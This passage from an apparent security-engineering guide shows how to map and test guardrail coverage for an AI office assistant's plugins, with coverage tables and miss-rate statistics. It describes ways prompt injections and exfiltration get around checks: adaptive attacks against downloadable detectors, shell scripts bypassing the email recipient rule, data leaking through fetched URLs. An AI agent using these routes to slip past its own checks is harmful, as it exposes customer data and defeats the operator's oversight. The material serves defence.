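Two checks that each miss 20% of attacks therefore greatly reduce the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but barely reduce the chance that at least one of a hundred does. Claude did better than expected from the table's last row, even though the attacker was adapting. Rounding may explain this, since a true success rate of 0.055% per attempt would give about a 5.4% chance of success within 100 attempts. Every attempt may also have failed in some of the benchmark's scenarios.

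Attempts against a screen are often far from independent. Sending the same text again will usually produce the same verdict, so an attacker has to vary it. Anyone can download some of the detectors that Liu compared, such as Prompt Guard 2. An attacker who correctly guesses which one a company uses can make thousands of attempts in private and send only a text that passes. The company would then record only one attempt, which its screen would miss.

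Repeating an attack, however, doesn't make it more likely to get past a fixed rule inside a tool. If its code has no flaw, the email server's guard will refuse a stranger's address on the hundredth attempt just as it did on the first. An attacker has to find a flaw in the code or an approved recipient who serves their purpose.

Alarms can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose the office assistant's layers together miss 4% of attacks, and the builder blocks a website after its first alarm. An attacker with only that website then succeeds 4% of the time, instead of 34% over ten attempts, because the first failed attack gets the website blocked. Attackers can set up new websites, though. A false alarm would also cut off a genuine supplier, so the builder would probably want a person to review each block soon afterwards.

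## How should a builder work out what is covered?

A builder can find the gaps by listing every route into and out of the agent, then working out which check, if any, would act in time against each of the four harms. For the office assistant's five plugins, this gives a table of 20 cells, and a check currently acts in time in only seven of them.

Listing every route follows from a principle called complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were writing about shared computers, and they noticed that a flaw which opens an unwanted route goes unnoticed in normal use because normal users don't try that route. The office assistant could work perfectly for a month without anyone discovering that its document store has no check.

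### From a list of routes to a table

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the routes by which data reaches the model. Besides tool results, these include tool descriptions, error messages, saved memories, reports from sub-agents and files that the harness loads at startup.
2. List the routes by which the agent's decisions take effect. The 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues identified are a good starting list, since they include easily forgotten ones such as jobs left for a scheduler.
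3. Make a table with a row for each route and a column for each harm.
4. In each cell, write down which check runs, when it runs, what information it has, and whether it is a fixed rule or a classifier. A fixed rule needs a search for flaws in its code, while a classifier needs a measured miss rate.
5. Mark the cells that are empty and those that have a check in name only.

If a check runs on a cell's route but can't prevent that cell's harm, the cell has a check in name only. The check may run too late, lack a necessary fact or look for something else.

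*Metis* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, warns that an agent can get equivalent effects from tools that pass through different checks, so a gate must report which routes to an effect it covers. For example, the office assistant's email plugin sends only to approved recipients, but a script in the shell might send an email to anyone. It would then be wrong to say that the assistant can email only approved recipients.

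Some routes exist only outside normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore extend complete mediation to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The Claude Code flaw that ran an attacker's hook at startup is an example of such a route. Maintenance tools are also easy to miss. The InfoQ article reports that its author's team found their own MCP testing harness open to the internal network with no authentication. Each such tool deserves its own row, because someone who gets into one may be able to add their own tool server.

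### Twenty cells for the office assistant

The office assistant has three checks. Assume that the gateway's screen is a detector for hostile instructions and does nothing else.

| Check | When it runs | What information it has | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's screen | After the tool runs, before the model reads the result | The text of one result | Classifier |
| Approved-recipient rule | Before the email server sends an email | The recipient, even for a saved draft | Fixed rule |
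| Two-table rule | Before the database server runs a query | The tables the query touches, and its first word | Fixed rule |

The next table shows which of them acts in each cell.

| Plugin | Hostile instructions in a result | Private data leaving | Harmful action | Prohibited content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher | Screen | Name only (too late) | Name only (too late) | Name only (wrong target) |
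| Email | Screen | Approved-recipient rule | Approved-recipient rule | Name only (wrong target) |
| Customer database | Screen | Two-table rule | Two-table rule | Name only (wrong target) |
| Document store | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Command shell | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The web fetcher's row is the most misleading. A builder could easily tick all four cells because the gateway screens everything the fetcher returns, but that screen runs only after the request has gone out. It can't stop customer data from leaving inside the web address that the assistant requests, or prevent a fetch that is itself harmful, such as following a link that cancels an order.

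A filled cell means only that a check runs in time and can catch some cases. For example, the approved-recipient rule still allows an email to Brightwell, and the SELECT check might pass a query with a hidden DELETE.

The document store and the shell account for all eight empty cells. The document store matters mainly because outsiders write some of the contracts in it. The shell is worse because a single command can read private files, send them out and delete the originals.

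### What one change to the routing repairs

If the builder moves the document store and the shell behind the gateway, the gateway screens their results too. This fills two cells, because the detector now checks contracts and command output before they reach the model. The other six cells in those rows change from empty to name only, because the screen runs after a command has deleted a file or sent data out, and it still doesn't look for prohibited content.

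The table now has nine filled cells, eleven filled in name only and none empty. A builder who had marked only the empty cells would think the change had closed every gap, when it had closed two of thirteen. The change is still worth making, but it only adds a check on what the model reads, and the shell is dangerous mainly because of what its commands do.

Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind its gateway, which it says leaves "no direct calls and no blind spots". The office assistant's three remote servers already meet that standard, yet thirteen cells were open before the change. Part of the reason is that the recommendation covers only remote servers, which leaves out the document store and the shell. Microsoft also uses network policies to restrict which outside addresses its servers can contact, and the shell needs a similar restriction.

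### Where the knowledge is

The principle of complete mediation favours one checkpoint that nothing can avoid, partly because a builder can inspect one checkpoint more thoroughly than fifty. The end-to-end argument favours checking wherever the necessary knowledge is. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue that a communication system can provide some functions completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points".

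The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet for errors, but the file might be damaged on the first computer's disk or in a program's memory, so the program that receives the file has to check the finished copy against the original anyway. Once it does, the network's checks can save time by reducing retries, but they don't make the final result any more certain.

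Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where gateways connected several local networks. The network checked each packet on its way from one gateway to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand. The author of a tool server could make the same mistake by leaving out a guard on the assumption that the gateway checks everything.

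The two principles conflict in the case of draft 4471. The gateway is the better checkpoint because every request from the assistant to the email server passes through it, but only the email server has the draft's recipient on record. The email server's guard can therefore check the recipient, but it doesn't run when a script sends an email some other way. The builder needs both that guard and a lower-level control that scripts can't bypass.

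Both papers qualify their principles. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise against relying on mechanisms that all users share, because a mistake in one can harm everyone. Saltzer and colleagues say applications should do their own encryption, but accept that a network might also encrypt all traffic automatically for a different purpose, to stop a misbehaving program from sending out readable secrets.

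"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also notes that identifying the end points takes care. For an outgoing email, the end point is the server that sends it. For a hostile line on a web page, it is the harness, which adds the text to the prompt. Every tool result that the harness handles passes through that point, so for hostile instructions both principles largely support a single screen in or near the harness.

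### A placement rule

Together, the two principles suggest where each kind of rule belongs:

- **Inline:** rules that need a tool's private facts or must act before a side effect. The approved-recipient rule is both.
- **Global:** rules that are the same for every tool, such as screening for hostile instructions or prohibited content.
- **In a check with memory:** rules about combinations of steps, such as sending customer data to a supplier only if the employee asked for it.
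- **In permissions and network controls:** hard limits that should hold even if every other check fails, such as keeping the shell off the internet.

Some rules belong in two places. The rule "No customer phone numbers in anything the assistant sends" is the same for every tool, but the check must happen before anything is sent. A global check on arguments can enforce it if the arguments contain the text. Cloudflare's WriteGuard enforces its own rules this way. When the assistant sends a saved draft, the arguments don't contain the text, so the email server needs the rule as well.

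A check with memory has to observe more steps than the ones it might block. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates observing a step from blocking it, and argues that a check which observes only the steps it might block loses the context for later decisions. For example, a check with no record that the assistant had read Dana Reyes's details couldn't apply a rule about customer data to a later email.

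*Agenra* (2026) describes one such check. Before a tool runs, the check compares the call with the state of the task and deducts it from any quota or approval, so the agent can't use the same approval twice. The application sets the rules at the start, and tool results can't change them. The check confirms that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer was right to give it.

Hard limits belong at a lower level, such as the operating system, because a builder can forget to attach a check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a wrapper covers only the tools a developer remembers to route through it. If the operating system instead sends all of a tool's network traffic to the checkpoint, an unwrapped tool's connection is refused. Controls at this level can still have flaws and gaps, so the Agentic AI Foundation's claim that nobody can get around them is too strong. For example, the design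 in *Stop Means Stop* forces only network traffic through the checkpoint. Files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine need further rules.

A server's own connections need limits too. InfoQ describes a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, fixed in March 2026, that let an attacker replace the identifier of a cloud resource with a web address. The server then connected to that address and sent its access token there. Checking who had called the server wouldn't have been enough. A list of permitted destinations could have blocked the connection, and a token with narrower permissions would have given the attacker less access.

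### Filling the remaining cells

Applied to the office assistant, the placement rule leads to these changes:

| Change | Cells it fills | Filled so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 |
| Put the document store and shell behind the gateway | Hostile instructions, for both plugins | 9 |
| Add a filter for prohibited content to the gateway | Prohibited content, for all five plugins | 14 |
| Check web addresses against a list before the gateway passes them on | Private data and harmful actions, for the web fetcher | 16 |
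| Give the document store read-only access to selected folders | Private data and harmful actions, for the document store | 18 |
| Cut the shell off from the internet and let it write to only one folder | Private data and harmful actions, for the shell | 20 |

The web fetcher's check would ideally be inline, but another firm owns the fetcher, so the gateway is the nearest place the builder controls. The changes also prevent some useful work. An assistant that can open only listed websites can't research a new supplier, for example, and a shell without internet access can't install software. A builder might reasonably leave such a cell open and ask the employee for approval instead.

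Even with all 20 cells filled, the second Brightwell employee's assistant would email Dana Reyes's record to the supplier. The website could be on the list, the `customers` table is allowed, and Brightwell is an approved recipient. Each row covers one plugin, so no cell represents a leak that needs three plugins.

A second, smaller table can cover combinations. The assistant has three main sources of private data (the inbox, the customer database and the document store) and three ways to send data out (email, web addresses and the shell), which makes nine routes. As built, the approved-recipient rule limits the three routes that end in an email, and nothing limits the other six. After the changes, every exit has some limit, but none of the limits depends on what the employee asked for. A limit that does still requires a check with memory in the harness.

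### Testing each cell

Any untested setting in the completed table may be wrong. Three tests cover most of the ways routing can fail.

The made-up word used to find which types of content LiteLLM scans can also test every tool's route to the model. The builder sets the screen to block the word, then puts it on a test web page, in an email, in a database row, in a document and in the output of a command. The builder then searches the harness's record of what it sent to the model. If the word appears there, the route it took bypasses the screen.

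It helps to use a different word for each combination of tool and content form. There are six forms (plain text, structured data, link titles, images, error messages and tool descriptions), so five plugins need 30 words. A word inside an image won't appear as text in the record, so the builder has to ask the model to read it out. In the office assistant as built, the words from the document store and the shell should reach the model. If they don't, the table understates what is covered.

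This tests only the routing, not whether the detector would recognise an attack.

A builder can test coverage with a call that the policy must refuse. Before each run, Toyoda and colleagues waited until the check had refused a forbidden action and the refusal had appeared in the log, because a container that has started may not be ready.

A builder can run the same test every time the assistant starts. The assistant would try to email a test mailbox that isn't on the approved list and to query a dummy table outside the two allowed ones. Employees could use the assistant only after the servers had refused and logged both requests and the mailbox had stayed empty. A similar test for every other check would catch silent failures such as the guardrail that LiteLLM skips at startup and the Claude Code hook with a mistyped path.

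*ZeroGate* (2026), another design for controlling agents' actions, recommends trying to bypass the check by calling a protected service directly with the agent's real credentials, then stopping the gate to see whether anything still gets through. For the office assistant, the builder could try to reach the customer database from the shell. If the server responds, its two-table rule still applies, but the results bypass the gateway's screen. With the gateway switched off, the web fetcher, email and customer database should all stop working. Anything that keeps working has another route, which *ZeroGate* advises leaving out of any claim about coverage.

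Monitor mode can reveal missing connections, but it can't replace this test, because it blocks nothing.

### Three hundred attacks without a miss

A routing test usually gives a yes or a no, but a classifier needs a miss rate. Suppose the builder sends 300 varied attacks through the screen and it catches them all. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* attacks is:

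(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest miss rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the value of *p* at which a perfect score has a 5% chance. Solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of attacks tested, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 attacks and no misses, the builder can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With 30 attacks and no misses, the limit is about 10%.

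*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the same formula when they have more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication shouldn't tell the next patient that the risk is zero.

The 1% limit on the miss rate applies only to the mix of attacks in the test. If the builder spreads 300 attacks evenly over 20 cells, each cell gets 15, and catching all 15 shows only that the miss rate for that cell is probably below about 18%. One miss among the 300 would raise the overall limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

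The formula also requires independent trials with a constant chance of a miss, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Three hundred light rewrites of one attack don't meet that condition, because a detector that catches one will probably catch most of them.

An attacker who adapts breaks both conditions. Suppose the screen misses 0.5% of the attacks in the builder's collection, all of them polite requests that resemble ordinary business. A random sample of 300 attacks has about a 22% chance of containing none of these, in which case the screen gets a perfect score. An attacker who discovers that polite requests work will then send only those, and the screen will miss nearly all of them. The 1% limit doesn't apply to these attacks because they aren't drawn at random from the collection.

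More random trials won't solve this. A builder can learn more by giving skilled testers the information an attacker could get, letting them revise their attacks after each failure, and recording how many attempts they need. Even then, the result shows only what those testers could do in the time they had. The 3/n limit is more useful when there is no attacker, such as when estimating how often a filter misses prohibited content in ordinary documents.

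### When to count again

The table describes the assistant on the day the builder tested it. These events should lead to a recount:

- **A new plugin.** It adds a row to the table, and possibly a new source or exit to the list of combinations. A plugin with one new exit would take the nine routes to twelve.
- **An update to a tool server.** Google's `execute_sql` went from reading data to changing it under the same name.
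- **An update to the gateway, harness or detector.** Defaults can change between versions, and so can the kinds of content that a check reads.
- **A new protocol feature.** If MCP adds a type of result or a new kind of request, existing checks may ignore it.
- **A change in someone's permissions.** Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a system which remembers earlier approvals must update them when authority changes. If the company drops a supplier, for example, the email server mustn't keep using an old copy of the approved list.
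- **A new sub-agent, saved memory or scheduled task.** Each can carry text or actions around a check that worked before.

A builder can partly automate checking for server updates. InfoQ recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each server's tool names, descriptions and parameters. If the hash changes, the gateway compares the old and new versions. It accepts cosmetic changes automatically and holds the rest for a person to review, which keeps reviewers from approving everything out of habit.

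It can be hard to tell which changes are cosmetic. A change to the wording alone could add a hostile instruction, so it would be safer to treat any new sentence in a description as more than cosmetic and run the injection detector on it. A fingerprint can't reveal changes in a server's code. To detect those, InfoQ suggests monitoring which addresses each server contacts and how much data it moves, though it takes two or three weeks of traffic to establish what is normal.

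Repeating every test after every update would be too much work for most companies. If each cell includes the date of its last test and the versions of the software involved, the builder can repeat only the tests that an update affects. The refusal tests are quick enough to run at every start.
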